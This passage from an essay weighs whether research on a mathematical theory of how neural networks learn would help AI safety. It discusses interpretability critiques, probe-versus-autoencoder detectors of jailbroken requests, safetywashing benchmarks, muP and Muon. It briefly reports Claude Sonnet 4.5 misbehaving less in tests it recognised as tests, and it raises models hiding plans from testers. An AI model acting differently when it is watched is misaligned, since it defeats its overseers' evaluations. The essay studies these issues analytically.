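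Experiment has a good record where people can recognise a failure and correct it afterwards, but the people who rely on it doubt that this will remain possible. A theory of learning is one possible remedy among several. Pachocki asks for better monitoring and slower development, and MIRI's argument for waiting would hold even if nobody used the extra time to work on theory.

### Too complicated to understand

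Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised interpretability for years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a neural network is a complex system, in which a huge number of weakly connected parts produce behaviour that none shows alone. They see no more reason to explain a network neuron by neuron than meteorologists have to forecast the weather by following molecules.

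Critics also argue that an advanced model is too large for a person to understand fully. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model about a billion times. If that were possible without losing anything important, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A shorter description can still capture the main patterns, but it will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

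The other half of their case is a list of disappointments:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's decision. A 2020 test found that the maps from one such method barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different dataset it responded to other kinds altogether.
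- DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla did a single task, and their explanation held up less well after a slight change in the task's format.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that interpretability has had almost no returns and that funders should scale it down.

The disappointments listed, including the failure of saliency maps, came from attempts to describe trained networks. They show at most that those attempts have not helped yet, and they are not evidence against a theory of how networks learn. Deep-learning theory has its own record of slow progress.

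The argument about size applies only partly to a theory of learning, because the description of a process can be much shorter than its product. A few lines of code can print a trillion digits of pi, and the code that trains a network is also short. But training also depends on a huge amount of data, so a usable theory would need a short summary of that data. Simon and colleagues think one may exist, because in many cases models seem to learn from a small set of statistics. They can't yet say which statistics those are, or whether they stay the same throughout training.

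The point about unusual cases does apply to learning mechanics too, and it may be a bigger problem there than for interpretability. An interpretability researcher can at least examine what happens inside a network on one strange input, whereas learning mechanics aims to predict averages.

The comparison with the weather, though, supports the theorists' case. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules but use equations for pressure, temperature and wind. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to find the level at which the most general rules hold and work there. Simon and colleagues aim to do much the same by looking for laws about coarse quantities such as the loss.

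Simon and colleagues respond to the charge that the systems are too complicated by arguing that theories of small pieces are useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. Their examples include formulas for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data, and methods for tracing a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. Tracing might help investigate a dangerous behavior, but most of their examples make training cheaper or more effective rather than safer.

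Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that larger models might turn out to be easier to interpret, because they have room to settle on simpler structures that different models share. They also point out that the inside of a star once seemed beyond the reach of science. That example shows that such predictions can be wrong, but it doesn't make the prediction about neural networks any less likely. The complexity argument is convincing against the hope of a complete account that people can read, but much less so against partial theories that predict particular things.

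### The wrong level of description

A funder worried that AI systems will lie or pursue their own goals is worried about high-level behaviour, which a theory of how weights change during training may do little to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this objection to any approach that starts from small components. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the whole matters more than the individual parts.

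They favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. For example, researchers can record a model's activations while it answers honestly and while it lies, and take the average difference as a direction for honesty. Then, as the model runs, they change its activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × honesty direction

A negative strength would make the model less honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that similar methods have made models more honest and harder to attack, and have removed knowledge that people could misuse. Nobody needed to know how training had produced the direction.

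Simon and colleagues agree that high-level behaviour matters, but they expect researchers to need every level of description. Work on basic objects can change which practical questions people can ask, as knowledge of electromagnetism did when it made radiological instruments possible. The equation for honesty, for example, assumes that honesty has a single direction and that moving along it changes little else. Learning mechanics might establish when those assumptions hold. Without such a result, engineers have to test each direction separately and hope it behaves the same way in situations they haven't tried.

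A theory of learning can also be high-level. In *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), a panel discussion at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the DeepMind researcher Andrea Tacchetti distinguished a system's goal, the procedure it uses and the hardware or software that carries it out. He wanted theories of all three. His example was an agent learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players have to cooperate but only one can win. An agent that trains only against its earlier versions specializes in beating them and gets worse at the game. A theory of which opponents produce a good player would be a theory of learning, but it wouldn't need to describe the network's weights.

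Another member of the panel, Lorenzo Rosasco, was less encouraging, although he works on learning theory himself. He recalled that around 2005 theorists could analyse the methods people actually used, with mathematics precise enough to guide design. He said he was not sure that theories of deep learning were useful for deep learning. His doubt was about results so far, and he still thought theory in general was important for applications.

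Simon and colleagues give a reason to think the problem is more fundamental for some concepts. They ask the reader to write a formula that tells cats from dogs from the pixel values in a photograph. People invented deep learning because they couldn't write such formulas, and a formula for honesty would presumably be even harder to write. The objection therefore holds against anyone who expects learning mechanics alone to show whether a model is honest. It is weak against Apollo's plan to study learning at the level of behaviour by measuring how reward-seeking grows with training.

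### Better uses for the money

A funder could accept all these replies and still prefer to pay for something else. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar choice about its own work after directly comparing an ambitious tool with a simple one.

The ambitious tool was the sparse autoencoder. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons don't correspond neatly to concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few of them:

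activations ≈ *a*₁ × direction₁ + *a*₂ × direction₂ + …

For any one input, nearly all the numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are zero. Researchers hoped that each direction would be one of the model's own concepts.

The simple tool was a linear probe. Researchers label examples, say as harmful or harmless requests, and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. A probe takes little compute, but it doesn't break the model's activity down into separate concepts.

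In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two as detectors of harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a DeepMind language model with nine billion weights. They thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidents of the training data. To make the test hard, they added jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, to harmful requests. They also made alarming requests harmless, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples containing four kinds of jailbreak. To test them on unfamiliar requests, they used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making alarming requests harmless.

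The probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one direction from the autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 directions, it fit them and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues then trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the task needed.

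The autoencoder's one success was revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the comparison, but Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found them without the autoencoder, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise got similar results from simpler methods when they looked for flaws in datasets. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that detectors built on autoencoders did not consistently beat simple ones in difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues say their own result would not have been enough to change their plans, but together with negative results from other groups, it persuaded them to stop giving priority to basic research on autoencoders. They kept autoencoders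 as a tool.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's later move away from ambitious interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network. Pragmatic interpretability instead works on particular safety problems and measures progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. Under this approach, researchers should try the simplest method first and invent new ones only when it fails.

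*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents work at Anthropic as a model for this approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in some of Anthropic's tests, partly because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with noticing a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had once hoped for a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking. Wiblin described that most ambitious vision as "probably dead" in a 2025 interview with Nanda.

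By the pragmatic standard, a theory of learning looks like a worse investment than autoencoders did, because it is further from any test on a safety problem. But the comparison was about interpreting trained networks, and Barez and colleagues count the study of how models learn as a separate research programme from both ambitious and pragmatic interpretability.

A cheap experiment with a few thousand examples exposed the problems with autoencoders before any theory did. The episode might still be an argument for more theory. Researchers had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they had to be to become useful. They had also hoped that a model contains a set of true concepts they could find, and Smith and colleagues are now unsure whether it does. A mathematical definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list as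 an open problem, might have helped them see these problems sooner.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the habit of judging this work by proxy tasks. Other critics of DeepMind's move argue that nobody can say in advance what a fundamental discovery will be good for. Newton could not have listed the uses of mechanics before he had worked it out. This is true of every kind of basic research, so it doesn't help a funder choose between them.

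Nora Belrose, who has made the case for optimism about alignment together with Quintin Pope, criticised earlier theoretical work when she argued against a pause in AI research in 2023. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they turned to theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She thought this work had at best done very little to show how to align powerful AI, and at worst had done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as the expectation that AI systems would rigidly maximise a fixed goal. She noted that MIRI, which had led the theoretical work, had admitted failure. She argued that progress came from trying methods on real models and correcting what went wrong.

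Her history is good evidence against theorising with nothing to test the theories on. It is weaker evidence against learning mechanics, which studies existing networks. Simon and colleagues also want the field to make predictions that researchers can check with simple, repeatable measurements.

Belrose's optimism also depends on a claim about how networks learn. She argues that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that a secret plan to harm people does nothing to improve performance, so training would almost certainly weaken it. But according to Simon and colleagues, researchers have described this preference for simplicity precisely only in very specific settings. The calculations from singular learning theory also show how it could favour a simple but wrong solution. Experiments can test Belrose's claim on small models, but she applies it to systems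 that could hide a plan from their testers, where a theory that explained when the claim holds would be most useful.

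## The case that it serves the leading AI companies

Most critics so far have doubted that a theory of learning would achieve much. Others assume it would work but worry about who would benefit. The theory might make models more capable, and the companies with the most computing power might gain the most. Calling the work "safety" might earn those companies credit for research they would have done anyway. Long-term research might take the place of binding rules, and company money might influence what academics study. These worries need different evidence and remedies. For instance, publishing every result would stop one company from keeping a discovery to itself, but it would also let all of them use it to build stronger models.

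### Why settings for a small model fail on a large one

The clearest case of theory helping to train large models is maximal-update parametrisation, or muP. Before training, engineers have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the typical size of the starting weights. They can try hundreds of values on a small model, but nobody can afford hundreds of full-size runs. The obvious shortcut is to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one.

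*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows why this tends to fail. A network's width is the number of units in its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. When the researchers increased the width of a simple image network from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten.

Their smallest example has one hidden layer of width *n*, with input weights *u* and output weights *v*:

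output = (*v*₁*u*₁ + *v*₂*u*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*u*ₙ) × input

Under the standard scheme the weights start at random, with each *u* about 1 in size and each *v* about 1/√*n*. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so the output starts at about the size of the input, whatever the width. One step of gradient descent adds θ*u* to each *v* and θ*v* to each *u*, where θ depends on the data, the loss and the learning rate. Leaving out smaller terms, the output changes as follows:

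change in output ≈ θ × (sum of *u*² + sum of *v*²) × input

Squares are never negative, so the terms in the sum of *u*² don't cancel, and the sum is about *n*. The same learning rate therefore moves the output 16 times as far at width 4,096 as at width 256, so a rate that suits the narrow network overshoots in the wide one.

Dividing the learning rate by *n* would prevent the overshoot, but it would almost freeze the input weights. The sum of *v*² is only about 1, so the effect of changing them would shrink to θ/*n*. muP scales each layer separately instead. It starts the output weights at about 1/*n* and divides their learning rate by *n*, while multiplying the input weights' learning rate by *n*. Both layers then contribute about θ at any width. With θ = 0.1 and an input of 1, the average contributions are:

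| Scheme | Width | From changing the output weights | From changing the input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| Standard | 4,096 | 409.6 | 0.1 |
| Standard, learning rate divided by width | 256 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Standard, learning rate divided by width | 4,096 | 0.1 | 0.00002 |
| muP | 256 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| muP | 4,096 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Real transformers need different rules for different parts. With Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, muP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width. It leaves the rate unchanged for the word embeddings, the layer that turns words into numbers.

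These rules came from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues explain that under any scaling that neither explodes nor stops the network from learning, the network's internal features either stay frozen during training or change. muP is the scaling under which they change.

### Tuning a model with 6.7 billion weights

Yang and colleagues tried muP on a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights, and trained this small model 467 times with randomly chosen settings. About a fifth of the runs diverged. They then trained the full model once with the best settings, including a learning rate of 0.006.

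Training cost is roughly proportional to weights times tokens. The small model trained on 4 billion tokens in 350 of the runs and 16 billion in the other 117, while the full model trained on 300 billion. Counting both weights and tokens in billions:

tuning cost ÷ training cost ≈ 0.04 × (350 × 4 + 117 × 16) ÷ (6.7 × 300) ≈ 0.065

Yang and colleagues round this to 7%. The resulting model beat the published GPT-3 of the same size on most tests and roughly matched one twice as large. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 72.0%, compared with 67.4% for the GPT-3 of the same size and 70.9% for the larger one.

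However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from muP. Yang and colleagues retrained the original model to rule out the effects of other changes in OpenAI's code, but found afterwards that they had given it a different way of tracking word positions. They also had to train the muP model at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging, and they lacked the resources to repeat the comparison at equal precision.

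An experiment with BERT gives firmer evidence that the transfer itself works. Settings found on a model with 13 million weights beat the established settings when used on a model with 350 million, and the whole search used about as much compute as training the larger model once. When Yang and colleagues copied settings without muP, training diverged.

Yang and colleagues call muP the first major practical result of their theoretical work. It made training cheaper and more effective, but it doesn't show which concepts a network will learn or how to make it honest. The hyperparameter search also costs less relative to the full run as models grow, because the small model used for the search can stay the same size. If the full run had cost ten times as much, the same search would have added 0.65% to that cost instead of 6.5%.

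In a 2026 podcast from Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon said that AI developers used muP a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era". He added that large laboratories have big teams that work out how each setting should change with scale, because the company that does this best could have the best model after the next training run. Because Simon is a leading advocate of theory, his account strongly supports the objection.

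### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss. It fitted a scaling law, a formula linking loss to computing power, to runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4:

loss = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is the computing power, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. OpenAI's prediction, made shortly after the run began and without using any results from it, was accurate. The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, after leaving out the 15 hardest and sorting the rest into six levels of difficulty. The forecasts were good except at the easiest level, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

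A fitted curve is theory only in a loose sense, since it doesn't explain why it has the shape it does. But it shows how the same knowledge can serve both commerce and safety. OpenAI says that accurate forecasts of a model's abilities are important for safety. A company can also use them to judge whether an expensive training run is likely to pay off. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data, computing power and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Its graphs showed computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders could see that the forecast had worked but could not reproduce it.

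### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For nearly a decade the default was AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues released Muon, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients and then evens out how strongly the update acts in different directions. For example, an update with a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another ends up with a strength of about 1 in both. Engineers normally still use AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer.

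*Muon* (2025) reports that the new optimiser needed 48–52% as much computing power as AdamW to reach the same loss. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek have adopted the optimiser for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports more mixed results. In tests on two language models and two image models, Muon had lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons when both optimisers had the same data. But AdamW did better on language for a given training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time. Poor tuning also hurt Muon more. With one randomly chosen combination of settings, Muon's expected shortfall from the best result was 13.66%, compared with 7.52% for AdamW. A group that can't afford much tuning may therefore gain less from Muon than a large company does.

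Simon and colleagues count Muon among the optimisers that theory motivated, but list why it works so well as an open problem. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) likewise says that when and why it beats AdamW "remain insufficiently understood", and that earlier theories don't explain why its speed advantage is mostly confined to early training. Muon is a weaker example than muP of theory leading practice, but it does show how quickly an improvement in training can spread once someone publishes it.

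### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Imbue disagrees with the critics and expects theory to spread power more widely. It believes that engineering neural networks on firm principles will make them easier to build openly and "harder to monopolize". In the podcast, Simon compared muP to testing a small model of a bridge, since nobody can build the Golden Gate Bridge ten times to see which version stands up. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's technology chief, joked, "Unless you raise enough money." Trial and error favours whoever can pay for the most trials, so reliable rules should help everyone else catch up. Imbue builds open tools for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this outcome.

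Some evidence supports the claim. Yang and colleagues released free software for muP, and PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training networks, includes Muon. According to Muon's page on PyPI, a public index of software, Muon was used to train a model to the level of the larger GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for $175 of computing power. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes an open project for Portuguese-language models that adopted Muon after training was much steadier than with AdamW alone in a trial on about 25 billion tokens.

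But access to a method does not close the gap. If a discovery halves the computing power needed for training, a university with 1 unit can do what used to take 2, and a company with a million can do what used to take 2 million, so the company still has a million times the university's effective computing power. In the formula for GPT-4's loss, with an illustrative *b* of −0.05, doubling the effective computing power lowers the removable part of the loss by about 3.4% for both.

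A discovery that improved *b* would favour the company more clearly. If *b* went from −0.05 to −0.06, the removable loss would fall by about 13% for a run of a million units, but by only 2% for a run of ten. Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, has suggested that better understanding might bring such improvements. He also thinks it might let engineers give smaller systems abilities that now appear only in larger ones, which would help the developers with less computing power.

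The direction of the effect therefore depends on what researchers discover. Even the open future that Imbue wants carries a safety risk, because cheaper training gives more people, including careless ones, access to powerful systems. A funder who mainly fears concentrated power might accept that risk, but one who mainly fears that AI is advancing too fast would not, since both the leaders and their followers would move faster.

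### When capability passes for safety

Companies can also benefit from safety research without learning anything from it, if the "safety" label makes ordinary improvements look like safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capabilities score. These scores accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on capabilities and on each safety benchmark. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and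 −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
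| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that bypass safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could improve its results on these just by training a bigger model.

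The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One measure of calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while another common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation because it also rewards correct answers. A report of better calibration might therefore mean only that the new model answers more questions correctly.

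The low correlations are less certain than they look in the table. Even if the 26 models were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty, and many of them came from the same families. The models are also old, so the correlations may differ for newer ones, although anyone could repeat the method to check.

A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. Truthful answers matter even if bigger models give more of them. Ren and colleagues reply that such properties will probably improve anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't solve. That advice is sensible if the improvement will come soon enough, but a property can improve steadily and still fall short of what a dangerous system needs.

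Another possible reply is that the study compares different models, whereas a safety method might make a given model safer without making it more capable. Researchers can check this by holding the model fixed. Ren and colleagues accept that this is good practice but say the norm is weak. In research on robustness to corrupted images, for example, early measures controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

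The study looked at benchmarks and did not test whether research on learning theory is safetywashing. But one of the causes it identifies applies directly to a new fund. When grantmakers pay for safety, researchers have a reason to present capability work as safety work. A theorist who studies learning rates could truthfully say that the work improves understanding and that understanding helps safety, without showing that this particular result helps safety. Ren and colleagues also dismiss "alignment theory" as counterproductive, but they mean long verbal arguments about AI risk, so their criticism doesn't apply to mathematical theories that make testable predictions.

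### Delay and influence

A company facing new rules could argue that nobody yet understands neural networks well enough to regulate them, and offer to fund research in the meantime. Funding the research would be cheap compared with obeying the rules, and a complete theory might never arrive. Simon and colleagues did not intend to support this argument, but a company could cite their remark that it is hard to regulate a technology we can't clearly describe. In the podcast, Simon says he hopes theory will give regulators better terms than the amount of data or computing power.

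This argument is hypothetical and doesn't describe anything companies have done with learning theory. The nearest evidence is Ren and colleagues' claim that companies are especially prone to presenting capability progress as safety progress when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. The danger would be real if a government agreed to wait for a theory before regulating. A funder can reduce it by supporting research and regulation at the same time, without treating either as a condition for the other.

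Company money could also influence research without anyone telling academics what to conclude. Few universities have the computing power to test a theory at full scale, so companies can decide which theories get a serious test. They have more reason to help with questions about cheaper training than with questions that might show their products to be unsafe. Companies can also supply the problems that theorists work on. Simon says that when a laboratory finds a clean numerical pattern, it can "toss it to your friendly neighborhood theorist". The theorist gets an interesting problem, but one selected according to the laboratory's needs.

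None of this shows that company money has distorted learning theory. Simon's position at Imbue has not stopped him from publishing, and researchers at Microsoft helped make muP public. A fair test would compare the questions theorists pursue with company support to those they pursue without it.

The physicist Surya Ganguli thinks universities should do this research because companies have other priorities. In Stanford University's *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, he argues that the leading companies care more about performance than about complete scientific understanding. He adds that they have little incentive to share what they learn, and that "walls of secrecy" are going up around them. He leads a collaboration of 17 principal investigators at 12 universities that promises to publish everything it finds. The Simons Foundation, a charity that supports basic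 science, funds the collaboration.

Ganguli's argument addresses the worry about company influence well but the worry about capabilities poorly, because the companies can read the journals too. The collaboration hopes to learn how to control training through the choice of data, which would be valuable for safety. But one of its members, Eva Silverstein, also expects the work to help people build smaller and more efficient networks. A company that keeps its own methods secret could use both results without sharing anything in return.

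### Whether the risk is worth taking

Theory might still favour safety, depending on what it helps people understand. Hobbhahn complains of a gap between capability and understanding. If the field already knows how to build powerful models but not how to make them safe, better understanding should help safety more than it helps capability. But muP improved understanding and still widened the gap, because it showed researchers how to train larger models but not what those models would learn.

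Murfet weighs the two effects more explicitly. He warns that singular learning theory is not yet a theory of deep learning and may run into fundamental obstacles. If it succeeds, he thinks it could help both capabilities and safety, much as thermodynamics was not needed to build the early steam engines but helped once the machines became too complex for tinkering. He then considers how AI might reach the general abilities of a person:

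- If trial and error would stall before that point, theory could supply the missing step, and research on it is probably harmful on balance.
- If trial and error would get there anyway, theory does less to bring the danger closer and may be needed to control the result, so it "may be a risk that we have to take".

Murfet thinks that people already know enough to build such systems but not enough to align them, so he accepts the risk. Engineering has progressed steadily without a general theory, which supports his premise but doesn't show how much sooner theory would bring the danger. A theory can save time even when it isn't necessary, and losing a year of warning might outweigh a modest gain in understanding.

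His case for alignment also depends on the unproven hope that the aspects of intelligence that matter for alignment arise for the same fundamental reasons in all sufficiently intelligent systems. If so, a theory developed on today's models might still hold for stronger ones. Otherwise, he says, developers would have to get lucky and stay lucky as their systems grow. Theory would still make training cheaper, since muP doesn't rely on this assumption, but it would lack its main safety benefit.

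### Conditions that a funder could set

Which questions a funder supports probably matters more than any rule about publication. Research on which training data make a model deceptive has a more direct use in safety than research on faster optimisers, which companies already have good reason to pay for. Murfet thinks that explaining scaling laws would help safety only if the explanation also revealed something about the structures that form inside a network, such as its concepts. A funder could ask applicants which safety decision their result would change, and whether anyone would pay for the same work if it had no bearing on safety.

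Ren and colleagues' method suggests a further condition, that researchers who claim their project improves safety should also report its effect on capabilities, comparing models of similar ability. A method that halves deception in a given model without making it more capable would pass this test, but one that only lowers the loss would not. The condition suits practical methods better than early theory, which may have no measurable effect on safety or capabilities for years.

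Secrecy would keep a dangerous discovery from rivals, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the work and give any company involved a private advantage. Publishing everything would let regulators and universities use the results, but also every developer. A funder could ask researchers to publish openly by default, but to get an independent review before releasing a result whose main effect is to make training much cheaper. The review would work only if the researchers agreed to it in advance and no company could see the result during the review. If a company supplies the computing power, the contract should let researchers publish findings that embarrass it.

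The GPT-4 forecast suggests a way for theory to serve the public more directly. OpenAI said it planned to record predictions of various abilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If companies had to file such forecasts with a regulator, including forecasts of dangerous abilities, the regulator could check them against the finished models and learn which companies understood what they were building.

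## How far theory lags behind practice

Simon and colleagues write that the effort to give deep learning a mathematical basis "has spanned decades", but theory is not necessarily decades behind practice. The size of the lag depends on how one measures it. One could count the years between discovering a phenomenon and explaining it, compare the models theorists have solved with those people use, or count how many of an engineer's choices theory settles.

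Simon and colleagues base their own optimism on five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions.
- The mathematics gets easier in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Coarse quantities such as the loss often follow simple laws.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training.
- Very different networks often behave alike.

### A network with an exact solution

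Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, asked why networks, like children, learn broad categories before narrow ones. They studied a deep linear network with two layers of weights, which can compute only what a single layer can but learns quite differently. The exact solution for how it learns first appeared in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

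In their example, the input names one of four things (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and the network has to list its properties. Both animals can move, and each of the four also has a property of its own, such as flying or having petals. The singular value decomposition, a standard piece of algebra, breaks the links between items and properties into separate distinctions, each with a strength *s*. The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between the canary and the salmon because it involves all four items instead of two.

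Saxe and colleagues assume that the weights start very small, that learning is gradual and that the inputs are uncorrelated. Each distinction then grows independently of the others:

rate of change of *a* = (2/τ) × *a* × (*s* − *a*)

Here *a* is the strength the distinction has reached inside the network, and τ is a unit of time equal to 1 / (number of examples × learning rate). With four examples and a learning rate of 0.0025, τ is 100 passes through the data. Growth starts slowly because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's, and both are close to zero. If *a* starts at *a*₀, it reaches half of *s* at

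time = (τ/2*s*) × ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

With *a*₀ = 0.001, a distinction of strength 4 gets there at about 1.04τ and one of strength 1 at about 3.45τ, or after 104 and 345 passes. A network with only one layer of weights shows no such order:

| Time | Two layers, strength 4 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1τ | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 1.5τ | 98% | 2% | 78% |
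| 2τ | over 99.9% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | over 99.9% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | over 99.9% | 75% | 98% |

The theory also accounts for a strange mistake. Partway through training, the network starts to predict that salmon can fly, because one of the two animals in its training data flies and it has learned to tell animals from plants but not yet birds from fish. The error grows and then disappears. A one-layer network never makes this mistake. Saxe and colleagues compare it to children's belief that worms have bones.

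Earlier simulations of nonlinear networks had already shown broad distinctions forming first, so the theory explained a known pattern. It also predicted when each distinction would form, and according to the Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?*, the predicted times matched the training of more complex networks very well. This is about as close as exact theory has come to predicting which concepts form when. But using the formula requires knowing the strength of each distinction in the data, which is easy to find for four items but not for trillions of words.

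Language models show a similar order. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) tracked the small version of GPT-2 during training. Verbs of giving and verbs of motion can both come before "to", but verbs of giving then take a recipient ("gave money to the family") and verbs of motion take a place ("went to the airport"). GPT-2's predictions began to separate the two classes 50 steps before they began to separate verbs within a class. With another pair of classes, both changes began together. A simple learner that only counted words learned the patterns of individual verbs first, so the text alone doesn't explain the order. Jian and Manning didn't test the formula for deep linear networks, so their result shows only that the order is similar.

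Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used how often words occur near each other to predict how a trained model represents them. They predicted that the directions along which words differ most should separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and that directions along which they differ less should separate finer groups. They found this pattern in simple word representations and in Google's Gemma 2B. Their theory doesn't cover the order in which the groups form during training.

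### Infinite width, where concepts stay fixed

Making a network infinitely wide simplifies the mathematics. In the usual version of this limit, the output is a sum over *n* hidden units, divided by √*n*. One training step then moves each weight by roughly 1/√*n* of its size, but together these movements change the output by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network widens. Each weight moves by about 10% at a width of 100, and by about 0.1% at a width of a million.

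When weights hardly move, a straight-line approximation describes the whole of training:

output ≈ starting output + sum of (starting gradient × change in weight)

The network's gradients at the start of training give the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Theorists can calculate the kernel from the architecture before training starts, then use it with the data to accurately predict the network's average error on new inputs.

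The kernel offers an explanation of why the same network can memorise random labels and yet generalise from real ones. The network needs few examples to learn patterns that are strong in the kernel, and real labels consist largely of these patterns. Random labels are spread over all patterns, including very weak ones, so the network can fit them with enough training but learns nothing useful about new images.

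Linearised models also explain double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data may fall, rise to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit every training example, and then fall again. The second fall contradicts the textbook advice against models with more weights than examples.

Even ordinary linear regression shows the effect. Suppose there are 100 examples with independent random inputs and label noise of variance 1. With *p* weights, the noise adds *p*/(99 − *p*) to the expected error when *p* is below 99, and 100/(*p* − 101) when *p* is above 101. That is about 1 with 50 weights, 98 with 98, 1 with 200 and 0.11 with 1,000. Near the peak, the only setting of the weights that fits every example tends to need very large weights. Far beyond the peak, many settings fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights.

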